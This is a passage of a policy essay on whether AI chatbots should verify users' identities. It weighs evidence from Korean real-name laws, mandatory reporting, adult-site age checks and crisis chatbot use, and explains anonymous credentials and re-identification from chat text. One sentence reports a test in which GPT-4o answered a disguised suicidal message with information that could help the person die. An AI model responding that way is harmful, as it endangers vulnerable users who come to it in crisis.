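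The study probably understates the effect of a new identity check. Most large Korean sites already verified people when they signed up, so existing members did not have to do anything when the law took effect. The law mainly reminded them that someone could trace their posts. On the other hand, the portal had been about twice as busy in the summer of 2006, and some users may not have returned the following year because there was no interesting political news.

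### Did real names reduce abuse?

Lawmakers accepted some loss of anonymity in the hope of reducing insults, but the evidence that insults fell is mixed. On the portal that Cho, Kim and Acquisti studied, the share of posts containing swear words fell from 5.2% to 3.7% in the first two months. In the same months of 2006, it had risen slightly, from 6.0% to 6.7%. The Korean communications regulator found a much smaller change across internet forums, where malicious comments fell from 13.9% of messages in 2007 to 13.0% in 2008, according to Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012).

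In *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming*, Cho and Kwon (2015) found more abuse on sites that checked identities. They analysed 13,219 political comments on 26 news sites during the April 2012 election campaign, after the government had announced that it would drop the rule and most of the sites had stopped enforcing it. On the five sites that still checked identities, 18.1% of comments contained swearing or name-calling, compared with 11.5% on the other 21.

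Identity checks probably did not make people ruder. The sites chose whether to keep checking, and they attracted different users. People who left ten or more comments wrote almost half of all comments on the sites with checks but only a fifth on the others. Cho and Kwon adjusted for how much people wrote, but they could not adjust for every difference between the newspapers' readers.

The study also found abuse in 10.7% of comments from people who logged in through a social media account, which let other readers see their profile, and in 17.0% of comments from people who did not. People chose how to log in, so those who were already more polite may have been more willing to show their profile. But the difference fits Song and colleagues' finding that people who shared a chatbot account changed what they wrote because someone they knew might read it.

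### Why the Constitutional Court struck the rule down

Media Today, an online newspaper, challenged the rule, as did three people who had tried to comment anonymously on YouTube and on two Korean news sites. The newspaper argued that the inconvenience of verification had driven users away and reduced its income. On 23 August 2012, all eight judges of the Constitutional Court found the law unconstitutional.

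The court accepted that the law had a legitimate aim, because people who know they can be traced may be more careful about what they post. But it objected that the law did too much harm in pursuing that aim. According to Lee, the judges said that the rule discouraged people from voicing dissent because they feared punishment. The Korean civic group PSPD reports in *Welcoming the Constitutional Court’s Decision against Real Name Registration* that the court found a chilling effect even on people whose writing was legitimate, which is the harm Schauer described. Cho and Kwon add that, in the court's view, the rule served only a limited public interest once people could talk on social networks and messaging apps that it did not cover.

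The ruling is weak evidence of how many people held back, because the judges were deciding whether a restriction was justified, not measuring its effect. Choi reports in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System* that in 2022 the court voted five to four to uphold identity checks in a narrower setting, message boards run by public institutions.

People had good reason to worry about their stored names. *Internet identity verification rule struck down in 2012*, by the Korean digital-rights group Open Net, describes how investigators obtained the identities of vast numbers of people who wrote online, without warrants and without telling them. In 2011, hackers allegedly stole the personal details of 35 million people from SK Communications, which ran two of the country's best-known sites. Inside Privacy wrote that the real-name law made the breach worse.

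A chatbot provider could avoid some of this by deleting identity records soon after the check, as OpenAI's arrangement with Persona requires. But chatbot questions are private and often more revealing than the comments Korean users chose to publish, so a leak linking names to questions could do much more harm than one linking names to nicknames.

### When a doctor has to tell the police

An abused woman who goes to a hospital has usually given her name already, but where the information goes next may deter her. *Mandatory Reporting and Intimate Partner Violence*, from Mandatory Reporting Is Not Neutral, explains that most US states require health workers to report injuries caused by a partner, and that only four of those states let the patient refuse. Other laws require some professionals to report to child protection services.

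In *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting Laws on Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence*, Lippy, Jumarali and colleagues (2019) surveyed 2,462 survivors through the US National Domestic Violence Hotline. Over a third had sought less help because of mandatory reporting laws. Professionals' warnings that they might have to make a report often kept survivors from getting the support they wanted. Most survivors whose disclosures led to a report said it made their situation worse.

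The National LGBTQ Domestic Violence Capacity Building Learning Center's *There's No One I Can Trust* quotes respondents to a survey of more than 3,600 people, conducted with the same hotline. "I stopped going to my doctor's office," one wrote. Another had decided to keep everything to themselves.

Lippy and colleagues' figure of more than a third measures something different from the 19% of untested people who gave worry about name reporting as a reason for not taking an HIV test. It includes anyone who held back even once, and those people may have sought help at other times. The study also had no comparison from before the laws existed. People who contact a hotline may be more likely than other survivors to have had bad experiences with doctors or the police. But the survey could not reach anyone who had given up on every source of help, including the hotline.

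Even so, a report to the police probably deters people more than a report to a health department. A health department that receives the name of someone with HIV can offer treatment. A police visit may provoke a violent partner, and a report to child protection services may make a mother fear losing her children. She also can't stop the report once she has spoken. In the decision rule, C is much higher for her than for most people taking an HIV test, and she often learns about the danger while she is deciding what to say.

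Fear of the police does not always measurably reduce help-seeking. In Ottawa, police publicised the prosecution of a man accused of not telling sexual partners that he had HIV. *Nondisclosure prosecutions and population health outcomes* uses records from 2008 to 2011 to compare HIV testing among local men who have sex with men before and after the publicity, and reports no significant change. Yet when the researchers interviewed 27 of these men, they encountered a belief that public health departments openly shared patients' information with the police. Either the men wanted to know their status enough to take the risk, or too few of them were afraid to affect the total.

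The experience with partner violence is the closest available comparison for police referral by chatbot companies. Warning users before they disclose something treats them fairly, but it may stop them from continuing. Without a warning, users may disclose more, but the company would betray some of the people who confided in it. Lippy and colleagues' findings also show why the victim's wishes matter. A policy that allows a company to share conversations to prevent serious harm to any person could cover a woman who describes how her husband attacked her, even if she came to ask how to leave safely and does not want the police involved.

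Someone who no longer trusts her doctor could turn to a chatbot that doesn't check identity. If the chatbot required her name and might contact the police, she would have to weigh the same danger as with her doctor.

### Tip lines and journalists' sources

Workers who report wrongdoing often need protection from the organisation they report it to. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires publicly traded companies to let employees raise accounting concerns confidentially and anonymously. Congress passed it after the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose executives had hidden enormous debts.

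The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive lets each member state decide whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports and follow them up. If someone reports anonymously and the employer later works out who it was, the directive protects that person from retaliation as it would a named whistleblower. For named reports, only authorised staff may learn the person's identity without their consent, except where the law requires disclosure in an investigation or court case.

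The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for investigators, reported in 2024 that tips had uncovered 43% of the fraud cases its members described. More than half of those tips came from employees, and about 15% came from people who did not give their names. But NAVEX, which runs reporting lines for employers, finds that roughly half of all reports are anonymous.

The gap probably exists because the fraud examiners describe only solved cases, while NAVEX counts every report, including complaints about rude managers. Anonymous reports are harder to confirm because investigators often can't ask the reporter follow-up questions. Neither source shows how many anonymous reporters would have stayed silent if they had to give a name. Some would have given one, and others chose anonymity only because the form offered it.

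Evidence about journalists' sources comes closer to a before-and-after comparison. In 2014, Human Rights Watch published interviews with 46 American journalists about their work since Edward Snowden's disclosures. Many said officials had become more reluctant to talk, even about matters that weren't secret. Some had started using encryption and disposable phones, or meeting sources in person.

These were journalists' accounts of why other people had gone quiet, and the Snowden revelations were not the only possible cause. The government had prosecuted several officials for leaking, and in May 2013 the public learned that it had secretly obtained phone records of Associated Press journalists. That episode is especially relevant to identity linkage because phone records show who called whom but not what they said, and the call alone can end a source's career. A chatbot user may face the same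 problem if an account record shows that someone at a particular hospital used the service the night before a complaint arrived.

### Drafting a complaint in a company account

The nurse who found bills for treatments no patient had received might ask a chatbot to help her write to a regulator. If she uses the hospital's account, her employer may be able to find the draft more easily than the finished complaint.

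OpenAI and Anthropic both document a Compliance API for customers on their Enterprise plans. It lets an organisation use its own monitoring software to retrieve records of what staff do on the service, including their conversations. According to Microsoft's documentation for its assistant Copilot, Microsoft stores employees' prompts and the assistant's replies, and authorised administrators can search them with the same tools they use to find emails for a lawsuit. The employer can also set a rule that preserves the records after an employee deletes them from view.

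Managers do not necessarily read every chat. Organisations usually limit access to a few administrators, and many keep records for legal or security reasons. Privacy and employment law may restrict how they use those records, especially in Europe. But the nurse cannot know whether anyone is searching the chats for the name of the billing department, and the administrators work for the organisation she wants to report.

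An anonymous tip line would not solve this, because even if she left her name off the complaint, the hospital might find the same sentences in a draft stored under her staff account. She would be safer using a personal account on her own phone, as long as she had not signed up with her work email. If she showed a passport to open that account, a verification company would learn her name, but it would have no obvious reason to tell the hospital.

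## What happens to safety when people turn elsewhere

Someone who gives up on a chatbot because it asks for her name still needs help. A woman bleeding after a miscarriage might phone a clinic, search the web, post on a forum, try an AI system with fewer safeguards, or tell no one and hope the bleeding stops. Researchers call this move to another source of help, or to none, displacement. A clinic might help her more than the chatbot would have, but waiting could kill her. The effect on safety therefore depends on how many people give up on the chatbot, where they go instead, and how good the help is there.

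No published study appears to have tracked what people do after reaching a chatbot's identity check. The best measurements of people turning elsewhere come from adult websites, which a growing number of governments have required to check visitors' ages since 2023. Watching pornography is rarely urgent, but like asking about a miscarriage, it is lawful, and many adults would hate to have it linked to their names.

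### How many people turn back

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring User Responses to Online Age Verification Mechanisms Through A Deceptive Experiment*, randomly assigned 1,635 people to different age checks. The participants had answered adverts on Reddit, Meta's platforms and an adult advertising network, and thought they had joined a study of R-rated romantic films. Before seeing any clips, they had to prove their age to AgeGuardian, a company the researchers had invented. No document or photograph left anyone's device.

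| Age check | Share who completed it |
|---|---|
| Ticking a box | 99% |
| Giving an email address to check against databases | 86% |
| Face scan | 51% |
| Government ID | 23% |
| Government ID, with a promise to use the data only for the check | 24% |
| Government ID, with a further promise to delete the data | 27% |
| Government ID plus a test that a live person is present | 18% |

The promises made no significant difference, which is discouraging for chatbot companies that make similar ones. The email result suggests that people react more to how intrusive a check looks than to how much it reveals. Six in seven people completed the email check, even though a commercial database can connect an email address to a real person.

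These figures probably overstate how many people would abandon a medical question. Participants had no need to see the film clips and had never heard of AgeGuardian. Photographing a document also takes longer than ticking a box, so some people may have quit because they were bored. One pornography provider dropped digital identity checks after a week because the process was long and users were abandoning it, according to Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026). But the reasons participants gave were mostly about trust and security. In slides on the experiment, Cranor (2026) quotes a participant who disliked a government ID "being able to be tied to what I watch online".

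Outside the laboratory, many people complete age checks. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, counted more than 69 million completed checks on 32 services in the second half of 2025. One person may have completed several, and the total doesn't measure how many people gave up.

### Where visitors to adult websites went

Louisiana began requiring age checks on adult websites in January 2023, and more than 20 other US states followed. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) used Google Trends to measure how searches changed. It compared them with a synthetic control, which used data from states without the laws to estimate what would have happened if the laws had not passed. Over the first three months, searches for Pornhub, the largest site to comply, were 51% lower than expected. Searches for XVideos, a competitor that did not comply, were 48.1% higher,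 and those for VPN services were 23.6% higher.

The first two percentages are similar in size, but Pornhub started with about three times as many searches, so its loss was larger than XVideos's gain. Out of 400 searches for the two sites before the laws, about 300 would have been for Pornhub and 100 for XVideos. After the laws, there would have been about 147 and 148, so roughly 105 searches disappeared, at least from these two sites.

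In most of these states, Pornhub blocked all visitors instead of checking their ages, so the 51% mainly measures the effect of a complete block. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, explains that Pornhub stayed available in Louisiana and used a system run by the state and its contractors, which told the site only that a visitor was an adult. Searches for Pornhub still fell there by about 35 points on Google's 100-point index, compared with an average of 34 points across all the states. An age check that withheld people's names from the site seems to have deterred about as many of them as a complete block. But this is only one state, and visitors may not have understood or believed that the system protected them.

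Google Trends records searches rather than visits, and it can't track people who hide their location. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) avoids both problems by using browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 US internet users whose home areas were known. The table shows what happened to every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 most popular adult sites.

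| What happened | Hours | Share of the affected hours |
|---|---|---|
| The site never restricted access | 50 | |
| People kept using restricted sites, mainly through VPNs | 30 | 60% |
| People moved to a site without restrictions | 10 | 20% |
| People stopped | 10 | 20% |

Four-fifths of the affected viewing therefore continued in some form. Brown and colleagues inferred VPN use from the time people still spent on blocked sites. They found no meaningful shift to obscure sites outside the top 25 and no increase in the use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine whose use had grown after Snowden's disclosures. Their data cover about two months after each block and leave out private browsing windows, where much of this viewing probably happens.

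British figures are a better guide to the effect of age checks, because all of the UK's ten most popular pornography sites now have them. The duty took effect for most of them on 25 July 2025. The BBC's *Pornhub says UK visitors down 77% since age checks came in* also reports Ofcom's figure for pornography sites in general, where visits fell by almost a third over the first three months. If both Pornhub's figure and Ofcom's are right, many of Pornhub's missing visitors went to other sites.

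Ofcom later compared estimated traffic at 58 sites. Visits to sites that had added checks fell sharply. Total visits to the 17 sites that never did were broadly stable, but 10 of them gained visitors, and one went from nearly 10,000 a day to about 25,000. The estimates miss some people using VPNs.

The Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child-protection charity, surveyed pornography users. The Independent's *Nearly half of Britons watch porn on unregulated sites* reports that nearly 45% had visited sites without checks since the rules began, and nearly 47% said they had cut down. ISPreview (2026) adds that 29% had used VPNs. The charity warned that sites without checks were more likely to expose people to images of child abuse, but ISPreview objects that the charity had too little data to show that these particular sites were riskier.

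An earlier case shows that people can end up on less safe sites. After Visa and Mastercard stopped processing its card payments, Pornhub's owner removed the 80% of the site's videos that came from unverified sources. Madio, Mitchell and colleagues found that Pornhub lost 37% to 51% of its visits, and that much of this traffic went to barely regulated sites, many of them malicious. Brown and colleagues found no such shift after the state laws. This is probably because XVideos still offered much the same content as Pornhub, whereas the deleted videos were no longer available on the best-known sites.

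People seem to switch to the nearest adequate substitute. If one large chatbot company required a passport, most of the users this deterred could move to another large company, as some of Vecchione and colleagues' interviewees had already done for privacy. If every large company required one, the nearest substitutes would be a search engine, a forum or an AI system from a less scrupulous company.

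Chatbot users could also turn to open-weight models, a substitute with no equivalent among adult websites. Developers publish the model itself, so anyone with a suitable computer can run it at home. No company then receives the question, which may attract a frightened person, but it also means that no company can notice an emergency. Regulators would also struggle to add a check to a model that is already on someone's laptop. By contrast, Ofcom has opened investigations covering 88 adult services, and 73% of them have since introduced age checks or blocked British users. It is unknown how many chatbot users would switch to open-weight models.

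### People who asked AI for help in a crisis

Adult websites reveal little about people who badly need an answer. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) draws on written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to an AI chatbot during a mental health crisis, and on interviews with 16 clinicians, advocates and other experts. The researchers recruited the 53 adults through the website and newsletter of the nonprofit Mental Health America in May and June 2025. About two-thirds were women, and more than a third of the 53 earned about $30,000 a year or less.

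Many had a reason not to ask a person. A third feared that others would judge them, 32% had no professional or friend available at the time, and 26% did not want to burden anyone. Some had a regular therapist, but one clinician noted that crises also happen outside office hours. One respondent was in distress over being LGBTQ+ and had not come out to family or friends.

After talking to the chatbot, 60% of respondents took a step that research on crisis care supports: 22% used a coping technique it had suggested, 20% sought professional care, and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. Another 16% went to sleep, which suggests that the immediate danger had eased. Nobody called a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one, and one person found the repeated suggestion upsetting.

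Some people used the chatbot before professional help rather than instead of it. One was desperate at night, calmed down while talking to the chatbot, and called a therapist in the morning. An identity check at the start of that conversation might have kept this person from both the chatbot and the therapist. But in KFF's survey, most people who asked AI about their mental health did not follow up with a professional.

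The study has no comparison group, so some of the 53 might have calmed down or sought care anyway. Four in five were satisfied with the conversation, but people harmed by a chatbot may have been less willing or able to answer a 45-minute survey. The survey also had no question about what they would have done if the chatbot had required a name. Even so, their reasons for avoiding people make it less likely that someone who turns away from a chatbot at night will call a person instead.

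### Is the other source worse?

People deterred from using a chatbot don't always miss out on good advice. Ajmani and colleagues cite research in which chatbots often failed to respond properly to teenagers' mental health emergencies, fell short of clinicians' standards, and struggled with ambiguous signs of danger. In one test, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, answered a thinly disguised suicidal message with practical information that could have helped the person die. Someone kept out of that conversation by an identity check would have been safer.

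Neither this research nor the studies of adult websites shows whether a leading chatbot gives better health or legal answers than a web search, a forum or a small open-weight model. To compare them fairly, researchers would need to put the same real questions to all four and have doctors or lawyers grade the answers without knowing the source, counting dangerous mistakes more heavily than small omissions. They would also need to have ordinary people use each source and say what they would do next, because a correct answer helps little if a frightened reader misunderstands it.

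The effect on safety would probably depend on the question. For the man who missed a court date, an official court page might explain how to get a new one as well as any chatbot could. The woman who is bleeding may do worse with a search engine, since a web page can't ask how many weeks pregnant she was. One of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents, whose heart rate had reached 200, asked ChatGPT when to go to hospital. People on a forum might have given the same advice, but perhaps not for several hours.

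Professionals are the clearest example of a better source than a chatbot. A doctor can examine the woman and prescribe treatment, and privilege would protect the man's conversation with a lawyer. If an identity check led people to professionals, it would do some good. But many people went to the chatbot because a professional was too expensive, unavailable at that hour or too frightening to approach, and an identity check doesn't remove those barriers.

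### What identity linkage could prevent

Linkage can also prevent harm directly, for instance by keeping out banned users who try to return, as the Tumbler Ridge killer did. But dangerous users can also go elsewhere, and they may be more determined than a worried patient to find another chatbot. Keeping a banned user off one service protects the public only if the alternatives are less useful for doing harm or if the ban leads someone to intervene.

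Protecting minors is a larger part of the case because so many of them use these services. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that only two-thirds of adults do. Evidence from adult websites suggests that checks can keep some children out. In a study tracking the devices of children aged 8 to 14, Ofcom found that 8% visited a pornography site in a given month, but 87% of visits lasted under 30 seconds, often too short to get past a check. Among the five children who visited such sites both before and after the rules changed, visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight. But one 14-year-old boy, who had used only Pornhub before, went on to visit 25 different sites.

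On social media the results were poorer. Before the new duties, 70% of 11- to 17-year-olds remembered seeing harmful content in the previous four weeks, compared with 73% a few months after. Some of the largest services estimated age from behaviour, as OpenAI does, and Ofcom has "serious doubts" about some systems of this kind. A chatbot company might respond to those doubts by switching to face scans or documents, which Lin and colleagues found adults were least likely to complete. Email checks, which British adult sites use within Ofcom's guidance, might be a compromise, although they do little for a person who wants to stay anonymous.

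A name can also help rescuers find someone. Ajmani and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that 0.15% of active ChatGPT users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which would be about 1.2 million people among 800 million weekly users. If names allowed rescuers to reach one in 1,000 of them in time, they would reach 1,200 people. If fear of a police visit made one in 100 say nothing, 12,000 people would go without whatever help the chatbot offered. Both rates are guesses, and no company has published measured ones.

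### A balance with invented numbers

Suppose one million people have a sensitive question for a chatbot in a given year. If one in ten meets an identity check and half of those turn back, 50,000 people are deterred. The table tracks what happens to these 50,000 people. All the figures are invented, and "serious harm" means something like a death, a lasting injury or a violent assault. The third column compares each alternative with asking the chatbot, so a negative number means the alternative is safer.

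| Where they turn | People | Change in serious harms per 10,000 people | Change in serious harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professional | 10,000 | −10 | −10 |
| Another online source | 25,000 | +2 | +5 |
| An AI system with fewer safeguards | 5,000 | +10 | +5 |
| No one | 10,000 | +20 | +20 |
| Total | 50,000 | | +20 |

The check causes 30 serious harms and prevents 10, for a net cost of 20. To make up for that, it has to stop some dangerous users. Suppose one in ten of the users it stops would otherwise have seriously hurt one person, and none of them carries on elsewhere. The number it must stop is then

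net harm ÷ (chance that a stopped user would have hurt someone × chance that stopping them prevents it)

or 20 ÷ (0.1 × 1) = 200. That is one dangerous user for every 5,000 people with a sensitive question. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers.

| Changed assumption | Net serious harms | Dangerous users the check must stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 200 |
| Everyone must show ID, and 75% turn back | 300 | 3,000 |
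| Other online sources are as safe as the chatbot | 15 | 150 |
| Asking no one is five times as risky | 100 | 1,000 |
| Those who would have asked no one see a professional instead | −10 | 0 |
| One in 100 stopped users would have hurt someone, not one in ten | 20 | 2,000 |
| Four in five dangerous users carry on elsewhere | 20 | 1,000 |

The quality of other online sources matters less than one might expect, because the table assumes they are only slightly riskier than the chatbot. If they were as risky as asking no one, the net harm would rise to 65. The result also depends heavily on what happens to people who would otherwise ask no one. If they all saw a professional, the check would prevent more harm than it causes, even if it never stopped a dangerous user.

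Protecting minors would also change the balance. In the original case, a check that also spared 20 children from serious harm would break even without stopping anyone dangerous. George Ford of the Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank, made a related calculation for adult websites and concluded that the ratio of minors deterred to adults deterred would have to exceed 25 to 1 if adults' rights counted as much as preventing harm to minors. Biometric Update's *Age verification for porn has unintended Constitutional costs* criticised the study for making familiar mistakes, including in its argument about VPNs. Ford relied on Google searches, which don't reveal the searcher's age. His ratio also depends on how one weighs a lost right against a prevented harm. The balance above leaves out rights, so it doesn't count an adult who comes to no harm but never gets her answer.

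Evidence can narrow some of these inputs. Lin and colleagues' results make 75% plausible when the check requires a document and the need is weak. The small effects in the HIV studies suggest a much lower figure when people have a strong reason to ask and still have an anonymous option. The table's share for "no one" comes from Brown and colleagues' data, in which a fifth of the affected viewing stopped. People with a medical question might be more persistent, or they might give up more easily if every other source frightened them too.

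Almost no evidence exists on the harm rates or the number of dangerous users. Providers could supply some of it by publishing how many banned users their identity checks catch, how many of those had made credible threats, and how many people abandon a check partway through. A check that few people encounter could plausibly prevent more harm than it causes, especially if it protects children. Requiring a passport from everyone would need a far larger benefit to justify it, and no provider has shown one.

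## Can a service check users without knowing who asked what?

Identity checks would be easier to justify if they could keep out children and banned users without leaving a record of who asked what. Cryptographers worked out the core of a solution in the 1980s, and several large companies now use it for other purposes. It can hide a user's name from a chatbot company, but the company still sees what the user types.

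### How an anonymous credential works

Suppose the woman who wants to ask about bleeding after a miscarriage is 31 and lives in a state that bans abortion. The chatbot requires proof that she is an adult. With an anonymous credential, she proves her age to a separate issuer, such as a bank or a licensing office, and the chatbot company accepts the issuer's signature as proof.

Her phone picks a long random number, which will be her token, and disguises it using a second number that never leaves the phone. She shows the issuer her passport, and her phone sends the disguised token. The issuer signs it with a key that it uses only for adults. The phone then removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original token. When she opens the chatbot, the phone sends the token and the signature. The provider checks the signature with the issuer's published key and confirms that nobody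 has used the token before. The issuer saw only the disguised token, so it would not recognise the original even if the provider sent it a copy.

One way to do this is a blind signature based on RSA, a widely used form of encryption. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a published number n. The issuer also publishes a number e and keeps a matching number d secret. Raising a number to the power e and then to the power d gives the original number back. If t is the token and r is the disguise, the steps are:

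disguised token = t × rᵉ

after the issuer signs = (t × rᵉ)ᵈ = tᵈ × r

after the phone divides by r = tᵈ

In an example with tiny numbers, n is 33, e is 3 and d is 7. The token is 5 and the disguise is 2. The phone computes 5 × 2³ = 40 and sends the remainder when divided by 33, which is 7. The issuer computes 7⁷ and returns its remainder, 28, which the phone divides by 2 to get 14. The provider then confirms that 14³ leaves a remainder of 5, matching the token. The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, while the provider has seen only 5 and 14. Any other valid token would also have become 7 with a suitable disguise, so the issuer cannot tell from its record which token it signed. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and scramble the token before signing to prevent forged signatures.

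| | What they could learn | What the tokens would not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Her name, her date of birth and when she collected tokens | Whether she used them, where, or what she asked |
| Chatbot provider | Her question, that she is an adult, and her IP address unless something hides it | Her name |
| Court that orders records from both | Everything in the two rows above | Which question was hers |

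A prosecutor might still find her through her IP address or her phone. Timing could also identify her if she collected a token at 3:02 and someone used one at 3:03, so her phone should collect tokens well in advance.

*PACT*, a proposal from Firefox maker Mozilla, explains that a token also reveals who issued it, so one from Tennessee's licensing office would suggest that its holder lives in Tennessee. Newer methods can prove that a token came from one of several accepted issuers without revealing which.

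Privacy Pass, a 2018 protocol, issues tokens that nobody can trace to their holders, even if the issuer and the website compare records. According to Mozilla, Apple uses it for its private AI servers, Chrome for hiding IP addresses, and the search engine Kagi for private searches. None of these uses is an age check, and OpenAI and Anthropic still have people submit a document or a selfie to Persona.

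### Limits without names

Tokens can also limit abuse. Suppose an issuer gives each adult 100 tokens a month and a chatbot takes one per conversation. A spammer with one passport could start only 100 conversations a month, and nobody would need to know the spammer's name.

*Anonymous Credit Tokens* (2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, describes a more flexible version. A user with 100 credits could spend 30 and receive anonymous change worth 70. The provider could detect an attempt to spend the same credits twice, but couldn't tell that two payments came from the same person. Under Mozilla's proposal, a site could raise or lower a user's hidden balance based on their behavior. To ban someone, it would refuse to return an updated credential.

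Such a ban could address one of the failures before the Tumbler Ridge attack, when a banned user opened a second account. If each person could get only one credential a year, a banned user would have to wait for the next one. A permanent ban is harder to enforce, because the issuer doesn't know whom to refuse. IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), another draft, lists blocklists and behaviour audits among the features its design does not support.

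Nobody could easily trace an attacker either. If someone described plans for a shooting, the provider could give police the conversation and perhaps an IP address, but no name. Cryptographers can design credentials that let a chosen authority identify the user, for instance under a court order, but then the woman would have to wonder whether a prosecutor could get such an order against her.

The same problem arises when a user is in danger. A chatbot can ask someone who has taken an overdose where they are, but if they stop replying, it may have no way to send help.

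### Other ways to break the link

Other designs hide different parts of the link between a name and a question. Relay services forward questions to an AI company without the user's name or IP address. Secure enclaves are sealed parts of a computer that even its operator should be unable to read.

| Design | What the provider lacks | Main weakness | In use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No account | A name | The IP address may lead to the user | ChatGPT, among others |
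| Temporary chat | A lasting copy of the chat | The provider still holds it for a while | Several large chatbots |
| Separate identity record | A passport image on its own systems | The provider may be able to look it up | OpenAI and Anthropic, through Persona |
| Relay service | A name and an IP address | The user must trust the relay | Brave Leo, Duck.ai |
| Secure enclave | Text that its staff can read | Staff cannot look into an emergency | Some Apple, Google and Meta services |

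Deleting data quickly protects people only if every copy is deleted. New York's deletion rule, for example, covers information from the age check but not the chat. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, the law professor Theodore Christakis (2026) compared the published terms and settings of five chatbots in February 2026. He found that once human reviewers had seen a Gemini chat, Google could keep it for up to three years, even if the user deleted it. Temporary chats stay out of the user's history, but providers rarely promise that staff can't see them.

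Enclaves offer stronger protection. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, launched in 2024, stores nothing after answering a request, and outsiders can verify its software. Meta introduced a similar system for AI features in WhatsApp in 2025. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* that enclaves work only with certain models or providers. Relays work with almost any chatbot, but the AI company can still read the questions. OA Chat is a recent attempt to stop AI companies from linking questions to users.

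### Sealed Mode

Temporary chats don't suit someone with a long illness, because a chatbot that remembers her medicines and allergies may give safer answers. Christakis therefore proposes "Sealed Mode", a clearly labelled part of a chatbot for health conversations. The provider would not train on these conversations, show adverts beside them or use them to target adverts elsewhere. It would delete them quickly by default, and staff would not read random samples. A user could choose to keep a health profile that she could view or delete at any time and that the rest of the service could not use.

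The proposal makes an exception for emergencies. Software could look for signs of imminent self-harm, and a serious alert could lead to human review under set criteria and be recorded for auditors. To stop people from using the mode to hide other activity, the chatbot would answer only questions about health and well-being. This limit could frustrate the nurse who wants to know how to taper off opioids and whether treatment could affect her licence, because her second question is about law. Christakis thinks the same approach could extend to legal advice.

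Sealed Mode's fast deletion and encryption would leave less for a court to demand or a hacker to steal. It would not make anyone anonymous, since the provider might still know the woman's name, and Christakis does not aim to put users beyond the reach of the law. Sealed Mode was still a proposal in March 2026, and Christakis leaves open whether companies, standards bodies or regulators should certify it.

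### When the words identify the writer

If the woman types her name or uploads a lab report, even the best credential can't keep her anonymous. Subtler clues can also identify people. Pham and colleagues tested this on 172,509 conversations by about 25,000 users of OpenAI's models and 3,989 conversations by 146 programmers using AI coding tools. They treated the latest quarter of the conversations as anonymous and the earlier ones as history the provider could already link to users. Software converted each conversation into a list of numbers representing its content, then matched each anonymous conversation to the most similar earlier one.

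| | Programmers | General users |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly identified from at least one conversation | 50–75% | Up to about 10% |
| Random guessing | Up to 5% | Up to 1% |

These rates apply to people who already had a history with the provider, at a setting that wrongly matched at most 10% of people without one. The programmers' results come from only about 30 people. The programmers may have been easier to recognise because they kept returning to the same projects, and patients who often ask about a rare illness could be easier to recognise too. A person who asks a single question about a miscarriage is probably more like the general users.

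Even a 10% success rate could be dangerous, partly because the software also makes false matches. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot anonymously and half of them have a history under their own names. At the rates for general users, the software would correctly identify about 50 people and wrongly match about 50 strangers. A prosecutor who trusted the matches might investigate a woman who had never asked the question.

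Rewriting the text to remove names and personal style made little difference, because one recognisable conversation is enough to identify someone. The software could also group anonymous conversations by author much better than chance, so a name typed in one chat could reveal who wrote the others. A comment on *ZK API Usage Credits*, a proposal for anonymous payments to AI companies, points out that the length and speed of replies might also help link requests.

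Conversations also reveal facts that people never state outright. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) created 240 synthetic conversations in which one AI model played a distressed user, based on a profile from a US health survey, and another played the chatbot. They instructed the simulated users to treat personal information as private. A model that had not seen the profiles then read each conversation and tried to infer 21 facts, such as age, occupation and mental health conditions, with up to three guesses for each.

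On average, the model found enough evidence to guess nine of the 21 facts. Its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and one of its guesses was right 94.3% of the time. It therefore recovered 33% of each profile if only first guesses count, or 41% if all guesses do. All but one of the 240 conversations exposed at least one sensitive fact about mental health, and 45% exposed all six that the researchers considered most sensitive. The 94.3% figure somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because one of the facts was a distress score with only three levels, so three guesses could cover every answer.

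Wang and colleagues measured whether a model could recover facts about users from their conversations, not whether it could name them. In the most revealing conversation, the model inferred that the user was a 43-year-old woman who worked in medicine, lived with her child and had anxiety and depression. A stranger couldn't identify her from those details, but a hospital with a staff list might.

Clients in real counselling sessions revealed about as many of the 21 facts as the synthetic users did, but different ones. They revealed less about their mental health and more about who they were. For example, their age was apparent in 88% of the real sessions, compared with 47% of the synthetic ones. The study therefore probably overstates how much people reveal about their mental health and understates how much they reveal that could help identify them.

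### Do safeguards make people willing to ask?

A safeguard makes people more willing to ask only if they trust it. In *Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg found that promises of anonymity can greatly affect whether people are willing to take part. They showed 157 Americans descriptions of studies in which participants would talk to an AI model about medical advice or films. Each person read 12 of 864 possible versions and decided whether to take part.

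Anonymisation had by far the strongest effect. People were least willing when the researchers would link conversations to their name and email address, more willing with partial anonymisation, and most willing with full anonymisation. Keeping data indefinitely made people less willing than keeping it for two months, but keeping it for four years made no significant difference. It also didn't matter whether OpenAI or a US government agency had developed the model.

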